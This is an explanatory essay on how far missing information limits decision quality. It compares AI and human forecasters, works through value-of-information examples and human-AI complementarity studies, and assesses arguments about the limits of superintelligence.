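On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave it 50%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 49.9%.

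Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead in the summer was far from significant (p = 0.935), though this doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. For the spring, Metaculus gave a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been clearly behind or somewhat ahead. But they had closed nearly all of the 20-point gap from a year earlier.

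Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thinks the best language models are close to the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament, including first.

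No AI had clearly beaten trained teams in these tests by late 2026, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction had held. This doesn't show that their explanation is right. AI could have reached the human level because that level is close to the limit, or it could be on its way to passing it.

### Beating a market price

Prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, provide another point of comparison. A price of 36 cents on the dollar implies a probability of about 36%. With each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the price or crowd forecast from ten days before their answers are due, so a forecaster with nothing to add can copy it.

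*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the performance of 527 ForecastBench entries with the market's as of August. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The correction is necessary because, even if all 527 were exactly as good as the market, a test with a 2.5% chance of wrongly identifying an entry as better would identify about 13 of them.

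The 442 losses are partly due to a mismatch between two prices. Dominus describes the entries as losing to the price they were shown, but the scores in the test compare each forecast with the price on the day the forecast was due. That later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 on 3,175 questions, so an entry that copied the price it was shown would tend to lose. Dominus also estimates the score that the shown price would have earned, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) did no better.

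The finding that nobody beat the market is also weaker than it sounds, because the test could not have detected a lone winner, however good. To pass the correction, a single winning entry would have needed a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. The test resampled each entry's results 2,000 times, so its smallest possible p-value was 0.0005. At least six entries would have had to reach that minimum together for any to pass.

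Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the median superforecaster (p = 0.017) came closest. Dominus argues that these p-values can be read without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the test. If so, there is moderate evidence that the best AI system and the best people both improved on the market.

Most other entries had a lot of room to improve. ForecastBench ran its own models on the same questions with and without the market price and scored them on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. They averaged about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse on average.

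A forecaster who matches the market may still fall short of the limit. Suppose the public evidence supports an 80% chance of some event, but traders have settled on 70%. Five hundred bots that copy the price will all have an expected Brier score of 0.17, while an ideal reasoner would have 0.16. The bots' scores would plateau at 0.17 because they all copied the traders' error, not because 0.17 is the limit. Copying seems to be common. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

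Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the rate was cut. One such success is weak evidence of greater skill, because if the true chance was 93%, a forecaster who always said 100% would score better than the market 93% of the time and still score worse on average.

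If someone can make steady profits from public information alone, prices can't be optimal. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A trader with no skill, betting at fair odds, would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying money that much. But thousands of people bet on these markets, and those who lose don't usually publicize it, so luck is harder to rule out. Profits can also come from reacting to news a few seconds before others, which doesn't require better judgement.

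### Near the limit, or passing through it

The blogger Scott Alexander explains both readings of these results in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* and sees about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people.

The opposing case comes from Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study on forecasting American football games and films' box office takings. Prediction markets' errors were only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. If thousands of people betting money can barely beat a formula, there may be little more that anyone could predict. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable, for instance with salary caps that stop one team from hiring all the best players. Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams. The markets were only slightly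 better there too, missing the result by about 13.0 points on average, against 13.5 for a model based on wins and losses.

Geopolitics seems to be more predictable than football. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The markets improved on that by about 0.04 in the sports data, while Metaculus's professionals improve on it by about 0.13, so the limit in sport doesn't carry over to world events. The professionals still score about 0.12, and nobody knows how much lower forecasters could get it.

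Alexander tries to guess how well AI will eventually forecast, on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35, the best team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. Each guess assumes that AI's eventual lead over people will match some earlier advance.

| Assumed size of the lead | AI's maximum score | Its probability for an event that will happen, when the market says 50% |
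|---|---|---|
| Like markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Like the best forecasting team over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Like computers over people at chess | 85 | 62% |

Alexander presents these as rough calculations, and none of them measures how much information the news contains. The comparison with chess is the least helpful because both players can see the whole board, so a weaker player could make up the entire shortfall by playing better. In world politics, some relevant facts are secret and others don't exist yet.

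The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to. Alexander would be excited by an AI that could move a 50% forecast to 54%. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not meaningfully outperform people, and they might well say that an improvement of this size is not meaningful.

If AI stopped improving at the human level, that would suggest the limit is close to that level, but an AI that learns from human forecasts or relies on market prices could also stall there for a while because it is imitating people. The bots' gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance, so the results don't show whether they are stalling. Hurricane forecasters had reason to suspect a limit in 2018, but a better model later gained an extra day of lead time from the same kind of data.

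### Results that would tell the readings apart

The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the autumn of 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December. The new round will remove the two-year gap between the human and machine forecasts, though a tie would still be consistent with people being near the limit or well short of it. A clear AI lead that grew with each new generation of models would be strong evidence that people were not near the limit. If much more capable models kept tying with people for several years, over thousands of questions and without access to prices, it would become much more plausible that people were near it.

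Researchers could also keep the evidence fixed and vary only the reasoning, by giving the same documents and questions to models of increasing ability. If accuracy levelled off while the models kept improving at other tasks, the documents would probably contain little more information that could help answer the questions. Researchers could then add new documents to see whether accuracy rose again.

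Averaging forecasts can show that forecasters have room to improve, even before better models exist. Two ideal reasoners with the same data and prior would give the same probability, so averaging their forecasts would change nothing. But if the best available probability is 70% and two forecasters say 60% and 80%, each has an expected Brier score of 0.22, while their average has a better score of 0.21. If the average of several forecasts reliably beats every one of them, none of the forecasters has reached the limit for their combined data. Metaculus found a hint of this in spring 2026, when the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, though it warns that these comparisons are noisy.

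This method can't detect mistakes that everyone makes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year. One such surprise could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that both people and AI could forecast better.

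Alexander also points out that the evidence of parity comes from questions about whether something will happen. A decision maker more often needs a *conditional forecast*, such as how a tax cut would affect the chance of a recession. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts he spoke to thought AI systems still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions. Predicting cause and effect is harder still, because the conditions that lead a government to cut taxes may also affect the economy.

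Researchers also can't observe the results of a policy that a government rejected, just as they can't observe those of a treatment that a patient did not take. The institute is therefore testing forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, so they can measure the true probabilities that forecasters are trying to estimate. These probabilities depend on everything in the saved game, including things a player can't see. A forecaster given only a player's view could therefore be less accurate than the true probabilities and still predict as well as its data allow.

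## When new sensing and experiments restore the advantage

With one run of the blood test, no doctor in the two-treatment example can achieve an expected payoff above 0.76. A second run with independent errors raises this limit to just 0.772, because it changes the treatment only for patients who test negative and then positive. A different test that is right for 95% of patients of either type raises the limit to 0.95 in a single run. The old test would need ten independent runs to exceed 0.95.

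Sometimes repeating a test adds nothing. Suppose the errors occur because some patients carry a harmless protein that interferes with the test. Every run on the same patient then gives the same result, so a thousand runs leave the limit at 0.76.

### When new data are worth getting

New data are worth getting if they meet four conditions. First, their distribution has to differ between states that call for different choices. Second, at least one possible result would have to change the choice. Third, the result has to arrive while the choice is still open. Fourth, the gain has to exceed the cost. The clinic's cheaper test met the first condition but not the second, because its results were too weak to change the treatment.

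Delay can cancel the value of even an excellent test. Suppose each day of waiting makes a tenth of the still-curable patients incurable. If the 95% test takes two days, the expected payoff is 0.95 × 0.9², or about 0.77, barely better than acting on the blood test at once. If it takes three days, the payoff falls to about 0.69, and the doctor should not wait.

To compare gains with costs, suppose a cure is worth $10,000. Replacing the old test with the 95% test is then worth up to $1,900 per patient, while a second run of the old test is worth $120.

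### Why richer data reward skill

Suppose two states are equally likely and a single indicator points to the right one 60% of the time. A novice and a superintelligence both do best by following it, and both are right 60% of the time. With eleven independent indicators of the same quality, someone who follows the majority is right with probability:

Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75

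Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k indicators are right. Someone who reads only one of the eleven is still right 60% of the time.

| Independent indicators | Accuracy when reading one | Accuracy when following the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% |
| 11 | 60% | 75% |
| 101 | 60% | 98% |

Following the majority takes no great intelligence, but combining indicators of different quality takes more skill. If one indicator is right 80% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 74% of the time, so following the best indicator alone is better. The ideal method gives an indicator with accuracy p a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.39 for the 80% indicator and 0.41 for each of the others. The 80% indicator outweighs three of the weaker ones but not four. In practice, someone has to learn these accuracies from past cases.

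Recognising when several sources rely on the same evidence also takes skill. Suppose a doctor hears about a negative result on the cheaper test from the laboratory, a colleague and an AI system, all of which have read the same report. The result is 1.22 times as likely in type 2 as in type 1, which is below the factor of 1.5 needed to justify B. A doctor who treats the three sources as independent multiplies their factors together, gets 1.83 and gives B. This mistake lowers the expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.55.

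Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use the term *correlation neglect* for a person's failure to account for the evidence they share with an AI. In their model, an informative AI recommendation can make the person's decisions worse if the two share enough evidence and the person ignores the overlap. If the AI improves by drawing on the same pool of sources as before, the share of its information that the person already has stays about the same, so the improvement does not stop the person from counting that evidence twice.

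Two sources with different evidence can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease for which neither the doctor nor the AI alone can be confident enough to justify treatment. Suppose the disease affects 1 patient in 100 and treatment is worthwhile only if its probability is above 50%. If the doctor notices a sign that is 20 times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, the probability rises to 17%. An independent finding of the same strength from the AI has the same effect. Either finding alone has no value for this decision, but together they raise the probability to 80%, which is enough to justify treatment.

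### Patients with identical records

An emergency-room doctor can examine a patient, while a risk score uses only the facts staff have entered. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to test whether doctors had information that a score lacked.

Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three US hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score helps with this decision by combining nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and liver disease, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted an outcome as adverse if a patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome.

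| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of adverse-outcome patients admitted | Share of other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score is correct more often, but the doctors were trying above all not to send home anyone in danger. The table therefore does not show whether the score or the doctors had more information.

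To find out, Alur and colleagues sorted a random sample of 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups, each with identical values for all nine facts. Any formula that uses only those facts has to treat everyone in a group alike. Yet within the groups, the doctors' decisions predicted, on average, who would have an adverse outcome. The groups, with only about four members each, were too small to show which patients benefited from a doctor's judgement.

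Larger groups require a looser definition of "identical". A set S of patients is *algorithmically indistinguishable* if no prediction rule in some chosen collection F is more than weakly related to the outcome within the set:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α for every rule f in F

X is a patient's record, Y is the outcome, and α is a small tolerance. The covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities vary together. The definition depends on F. If F contains only simple rules, a better algorithm may separate patients whom those rules cannot.

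Alur and colleagues prove that, within such a set, a simple formula based on the doctor's prediction, Ŷ, can beat every rule in F. Its average squared error is lower by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. Suppose half of the patients in a set have an adverse outcome, and the doctor is right about 80% of those who do and 80% of those who don't. A rule that cannot tell the patients apart has a squared error of 0.25. The covariance is 0.15, so using the doctor's judgement reduces the error by 0.09, to 0.16. They also prove, for rules with yes-or-no outputs, that if rules in F could account for everything the doctor's judgement reveals about the outcome, the covariance within a set could not exceed √(α/2). A larger covariance therefore proves that the doctor's judgement contains information about the outcome that rules in F cannot account for.

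For the emergency room, F contained all decision trees with at most three questions on any path. This gave seven sets of patients. Among the 724 patients Alur and colleagues had held back, the doctors' decisions were still informative within these sets. But adding the doctors' judgement lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Using the doctors selectively looked more promising. One policy left the decisions in only one of the seven sets to a doctor and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 54% of the patients without adverse outcomes, compared with 77% for the doctors, but it caught 97.4% of adverse outcomes, below the 99% that guidelines require. This policy was one of 2,187 that the researchers compared on the same 724 patients, so it would probably do slightly worse on new patients.

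A doctor's decision can also affect which outcomes researchers observe, which statisticians call the *selective labels* problem. Someone in hospital has more opportunity to receive an urgent procedure than someone at home. If the same patient would have had a procedure in hospital but recovered at home, either decision looks correct afterwards, which makes doctors seem better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is much smaller here than usual, because different specialists decided on the procedures and the data include readmissions. It may not have disappeared entirely.

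The doctors had an advantage over the score because they had more information. The score reduces measurements such as blood pressure to a few categories, so an algorithm with the exact readings, the nurses' notes or a camera might pick up part of what the doctors noticed.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied the same method to X-rays of possible collapsed lungs. Radiologists were no more accurate than the algorithms on average, but their judgement improved the predictions for a group of nearly 30% of patients, whom the method could identify in advance. Their judgement also helped substantially where several algorithms agreed. Agreement between algorithms is therefore weak evidence that their predictions are as accurate as possible given all the information a hospital could use.

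### Measuring what a second source adds

Choosing the most accurate AI is not always the best way to help someone decide. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure what a new signal V could add to a person's existing decisions D:

Complementary value = best payoff using D and V − best payoff using D alone

They tested this measure with 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Two of the six facts about each house had meaningless labels, so people could make little use of them. One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14% to 15%.

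The AI with the extra facts reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points and the other AI reduced them by 6.0, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. When the display also highlighted where the AI's estimate contained information that people had probably missed, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. So people needed help using the extra information, even though the researchers had designed the task to ensure it was there.

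The same paper examined judgements about whether videos were genuine or fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own judgements about 15%. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgements contained about 30%, less than half of what they would have achieved by copying the AI.

A second source is harder to use when nobody knows how reliable it is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a person who knows how reliable an AI is can benefit from anything it adds to their own information. If they know only that the AI has some minimum reliability, they are guaranteed to benefit only when its errors don't overlap too much with their own. The more errors the two share, the better the AI or the worse the person has to be for the guarantee to hold.

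On questions from ForecastBench, the correlation between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models was 0.96. Asking the models to argue against the obvious answer lowered it to 0.50, but combining the human and model forecasts still improved accuracy by less than 1%. A high correlation need not mean that forecasters share mistakes, because two who both say 50% make the same error whatever happens. The human forecasts also had a squared error of 0.51 before adjustment, which is worse than always saying 50%. For predictions of social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and the same instruction made it negative. Combining the human and model predictions then reduced the error by about 6%.

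### What a randomised trial changes

In the earlier example, where patients chose their own treatments, no number of hospital records could distinguish between two extreme possibilities. In one, B would cure 80% of patients and A 35%. In the other, B would cure 30% and A 85%.

A randomised trial can separate the two extremes. Assigning treatments by coin toss makes each group's cure rate an estimate of the rate if everyone in the trial received that treatment, so the two extremes predict different results. With ten patients per treatment, choosing the treatment with more cures would be right at least 98% of the time at either extreme. Smaller differences between the treatments' cure rates need larger trials.

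Even a trial with unlimited patients does not show how each patient would have fared on the other treatment. Suppose A cures 70% of patients and B cures 60%. If A cures everyone whom B cures, the share whom only A would cure is 10%, the lowest possible, and giving everyone A is already the best policy. If A cures everyone whom B fails to cure, that share is 40%, the highest possible, and a doctor who knew which treatment suited each patient could cure everyone. Compared with giving everyone A, that knowledge would therefore raise the cure rate by between 0 and 30 percentage points, and more patients in the same trial would not narrow the range.

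Other kinds of data might distinguish between the options. Researchers can record a trait that predicts who responds to which treatment, or give each patient both treatments in turn. The second approach works for chronic conditions such as asthma, where symptoms return after treatment stops, but not for an illness that the first treatment may cure.

Trial results also depend on who takes part. If only a fifth of patients would ever volunteer, the results alone cannot rule out any response among the other four fifths. And many important decisions cannot be randomised on a useful scale. For example, a central bank cannot randomly assign different interest rates to many comparable economies.

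### A few good observations or many poor ones

Better data usually cost more per observation. Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data?*, compare two ways to spend a survey budget B. A cheap survey costs c₁ per response and reaches only a share r of people. A thorough one costs c₂ per response and reaches everyone. Each tries to estimate an average between 0 and 1, without assumptions about the people who don't respond. Using a simple estimate for each survey, the largest possible mean squared errors are:

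Cheap survey: ¼ × [r² × c₁/B + (1 − r)²]

Thorough survey: ¼ × c₂/B

As with the total margin of error for polls, more responses cannot shrink the term (1 − r)². The thorough survey is therefore better once the budget exceeds (c₂ − r²c₁) / (1 − r)². If the cheap survey has an 80% response rate and costs $10 per response, and the thorough one costs $50 per response, the threshold is only $1,090. The table gives the square roots of the worst-case errors, in percentage points.

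| Budget | Cheap responses | Worst-case error | Thorough responses | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 50 | 11.5 | 10 | 15.8 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 | 200 | 3.5 |
| $1 million | 100,000 | 10.0 | 20,000 | 0.4 |

By this standard, 25 thorough responses are as good as an unlimited number of cheap ones. This result assumes the worst case, in which people who don't respond may differ completely from those who do. If it is credible that the two groups' averages differ by at most 10 percentage points, matching an unlimited number of cheap responses takes 625 thorough ones instead of 25.

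Dominitz and Manski find a similar trade-off for imprecise measurements. If a cheap method can only place a patient's ideal drug dose within one of four equal ranges, 16 exact measurements estimate the average dose as well, in the worst case, as any number of cheap ones.

### When a little information is worth nothing

Suppose a test for the two types of illness is right with probability a, whichever type the patient has. The doctor's expected payoff is 0.60 if she ignores the test and a if she follows it. Raising the test's accuracy from 50% to 60% therefore adds nothing to the payoff she can achieve, while each further percentage point adds 0.01. Someone who funds one small improvement at a time might give up before accuracy passes 60%.

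Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found a more general version of this effect in 1984. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate and extend the theorem. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. The main conditions are that the probabilities of the signals change smoothly as the information improves, and that the best choice does not jump as soon as there is any information.

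For example, suppose the right dose of a drug is 0 for half of patients and 1 for the others, and the harm equals the square of the dosing error. Without a test, the best dose is 0.5, for an expected harm of 0.25. With a test that is right with probability 0.5 + x, the doctor can give 0.5 + x or 0.5 − x depending on the result, which lowers the expected harm by x². A 60% accurate test improves on guessing by ten times as much as a 51% accurate test, but it lowers the expected harm by a hundred times as much, 0.01 compared with 0.0001.

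The theorem does not apply when two options start out equally good, since even slight evidence can then decide between them. Rare but conclusive evidence is also an exception. A test that identifies the type of 1% of patients and gives no result for the rest is worth 0.004, which is exactly 1% of the value of a perfect test.

Economists also disagree about how to measure an amount of information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does. In the dosing example, the increasing returns disappear if we measure information by x² instead of x. A buyer can avoid this dispute by comparing payoffs and costs in money.

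Even then, the returns can rise and fall. Independent runs of the original blood test give these results:

| Runs | Expected payoff | Gain from the last run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | – |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.851 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.858 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.042 |

If a run costs $200 and a cure is worth $10,000, a second run alone loses money, because it is worth only $120. But a second and third run together are worth about $910 and cost $400. The doctor can do better still by ordering the third run only if the first two disagree, since otherwise it cannot change the choice. The first two disagree for 36% of patients, so the average cost of the extra runs falls to $272, while the expected payoff stays at 0.851.

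### Learning from a series of observations

Repeated observations will eventually identify a hidden state if the decision maker considers that state possible from the start, every rival state predicts a different distribution of results, the errors don't keep recurring for the same reason, and the state does not change. With independent runs of the blood test, the odds in favour of the true type typically multiply by 1.7 or 1.8 with each run, so it takes around eight or nine runs to become 99% sure of a patient's type.

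If the state changes, old observations go out of date. Suppose the illness has a 10% chance each day of switching from one type to the other, and the doctor runs the blood test once a day. Even a doctor who knew yesterday's type for certain could identify today's with only 90% accuracy, because one new result is too weak to override that knowledge. More frequent or more accurate tests could raise this limit, but a longer record cannot.

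The decision maker's own actions can also determine what it learns. Chade and Schlee discuss a firm that does not know how strongly its sales respond to price. Its sales are:

Sales = (α − p) × s + random noise

Here p is the price, s is the unknown strength of demand, and α is a price at which only random purchases remain. A firm that always charges α learns nothing about s, however long it watches its sales. It learns more at lower prices. If α is $10, the difference in sales between strong and weak demand is five times as large at a price of $5 as at $9. The number of observations needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so the firm needs only a twenty-fifth as many at $5. But it may have to give up some profit while it learns.

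Choosing what looks best each time can prevent learning. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients, while treatment B's cure rate is uncertain, with a 45% chance of being 60% and a 55% chance of being 40%. B's expected cure rate is 49%, so a doctor who always picks the option with the higher expected rate will never try it. With 1,000 patients to treat, the doctor could instead give B to the first 100 and continue with it only if more than half recover. Compared with giving everyone A, the trial results in one fewer cure on average, but the whole plan results in about 38 more. A more far-sighted doctor can therefore do better by creating data that the other doctor never sees. This plan is sensible only because a bad result does limited harm, so the example doesn't justify trying an option that might cause an irreversible disaster.

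### Experiments as a bottleneck

AI can now suggest explanations faster than laboratories can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 US and UK scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

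The scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented in the survey. A growing backlog also doesn't prove that good ideas are going untested, because many of the new hypotheses may be poor. Still, the results fit how scientists use AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages. These tasks help scientists use existing information but do not produce new measurements.

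Suppose a project takes four months of reading, planning and analysis and eight months of experiments. If AI made the reasoning instantaneous, the project would still take eight months, and a laboratory that runs one project at a time would complete only 50% more projects in the same period. Checking the AI's work uses up some of the gain. Hall reports that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but to check a prediction about a protein, someone has to make the protein and test it.

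More hypotheses do not help much if nobody can choose well between them. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hypotheses, five of them correct, and can test ten. If it chooses at random, it will confirm 0.5 on average. Choosing from those approved by an AI that accepts 80% of correct hypotheses and 20% of incorrect ones would raise this to 1.7. With 1,000 hypotheses of the same quality, the result would still be 1.7, because the same share of the approved ones would be correct. A more accurate screening method would help, but Byun and Wilder point out that while a scientist can easily ask a model to predict the results of many experiments, some have to be carried out to learn how reliable the predictions are.

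Automated laboratories could make testing cheaper, but the laboratories themselves can be prohibitively expensive. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

Better reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments needed. If one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. An experimenter can instead mix material from half of the samples, test the mixture to learn which half contains the contaminated one, and repeat with that half. This takes at most ten tests, provided the test can detect the contamination after dilution. Better design helps less when the process under study is slow. To learn directly whether a drug makes mice live longer, researchers still have to wait for the mice to grow old, which takes two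 or three years.

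## What the limits imply for superintelligent decision-making

A superintelligence that wanted to know whether a drug makes mice live longer might have to wait for the mice to grow old, just as people do. Some writers conclude from limits like this that a superintelligence would be much less impressive than its name suggests. That conclusion runs together three claims:

1. For some decisions, there is a ceiling that no intelligence can pass.
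2. A superintelligence would therefore barely outdo people.
3. Its overall power would therefore be modest.

The two-treatment example proves that decision quality can have a ceiling, since nobody with one run of the blood test can average more than 0.76. How much a superintelligence would outdo people depends on how well they already do. From the same single run, it could not beat a doctor who averages 0.76, but it would do much better than a doctor who gives everyone A and averages 0.60. A small lead on some decisions implies modest power only if power depends mainly on those decisions, the superintelligence can neither avoid them nor get better data, and its lead on other decisions doesn't make up for them.

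Suppose missing data turn a tenth of a hospital's decisions into coin tosses, for people and machines alike. If doctors get 80% of the other decisions right and an AI gets 95% right, their overall scores are 77% and 90.5%. If nine tenths of the decisions were coin tosses, the scores would be 53% and 54.5%. In both cases, doctors and the AI can expect to get only half of the coin tosses right, but the AI's overall lead is 13.5 percentage points in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

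People who take superintelligence seriously can accept that it would have limits. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), says that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It lists limits including the speed of light, imprecise measurements and experiments that have to run in real time. But it adds that such limits don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could, for example, "cure" ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

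### Dominitz and Manski's argument

Dominitz and Manski base their doubts about AI on a particular view of intelligence. Once someone has fixed the options, the payoffs, the possible states and a criterion such as minimax regret, finding the best option only requires calculation. Dominitz and Manski don't count skill at calculation as intelligence, because an abacus or a computer that calculates better than its owner is still just a device. In their view, intelligence shows mainly in drawing up a realistic list of possible states. The list is too short if it leaves out states without good reason, an error Manski calls *incredible certitude*, and too long if it includes states that credible information rules out.

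They use missing data to test this skill because only credible assumptions or a different kind of data can shorten the list of states. Missing data are also very common. The US government's monthly household employment survey had a response rate of 67.1% in July 2025, down from nearly 90% a decade earlier.

Dominitz and Manski then look at how machine learning handles missing data. Published methods mostly delete incomplete records, weight the remaining ones or impute the missing values, as some programs do when they fill in the parts of a CT scan that a metal implant obscures. These methods usually assume that data are missing at random. Dominitz and Manski found no published machine-learning research that made weaker assumptions and accepted a range of answers.

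They also criticise the belief that enough variables will make the assumption credible. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman advised researchers to add variables instead of removing them, because more variables carry more information. But with many variables, most combinations of their values have no past cases. Deep learning can still work if the true pattern breaks down into parts that each involve only a few variables, but that is another assumption.

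They conclude that AI with the current architecture will not do better than people at developing credible assumptions about missing data. They leave open the possibility that some machine could, whether through company research they haven't seen or through "a new paradigm" that nobody can yet imagine, much as people in the 19th century could not comprehend relativity.

Dominitz and Manski also call missing data a cautionary case study for the pursuit of superintelligence in general. That claim is broader than their argument, which concerns one skill in one kind of AI. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that such an AI would have no advantage over people in choosing assumptions.

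### What AI agents do with missing data

The weakest step in the argument is inferring the abilities of AI systems from published imputation methods. An imputation program only fills the gaps in a table. An agent built on a language model can also consider why the values are missing, calculate bounds and suggest whom to contact again. It may do these things badly, but its abilities don't depend on the assumptions behind imputation programs.

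Researchers have also begun to combine language models with the weaker assumptions that Dominitz and Manski recommend. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) considers a company that wants to know how satisfied its customers are, although many leave no rating. The company has chat transcripts for every customer, so a language model can score every chat. The paper assumes that, among customers with the same true opinion, the score is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. It does not assume that the scores are accurate.

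Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the customers leave a rating and 80% of those are satisfied. The model marks 70% of the satisfied raters' chats as good, but also 40% of the dissatisfied raters' chats, so it is a poor judge. Among customers who left no rating, it marks 49% of chats as good. If g is the share of these customers who are satisfied, then:

0.7g + 0.4(1 − g) = 0.49, so g = 0.30

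Overall satisfaction is therefore 55%. Without the transcripts, it could have been anywhere from 40% to 90%. With a five-star scale, a score of just "good" or "bad" can narrow the range of possible average ratings, but usually can't determine the average. In partly simulated tests with real customer-service chats, the scores narrowed the ranges by about 89%.

The language model produced a new kind of data, but people chose the assumption, which could be false. For example, customers in a hurry may skip the rating and also write curt messages, which lowers their scores. So the study shows that AI can help with missing data, but not that it chooses assumptions better than people do.

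Tests of how well AI plans such research give Dominitz and Manski some support. In *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) gave a leading language model 174 questions about cause and effect, based on data from published papers and textbooks. The model identified the right general strategy in 81% of cases but got the whole research design right in only 38%. However, the benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce an accepted design, not whether the design's assumptions are credible. Manski thinks many published studies assume too much, and a model could score well by doing the same.

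Agents can also run experiments, which no imputation method does. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on repairing simulated systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. Each model could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a repair. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found both a working repair and a largely correct explanation in 43% of cases. Models that tried a working repair almost always recommended it, so the main difficulty was finding one to try. When questions specified what to compare, several models answered more than 95% correctly.

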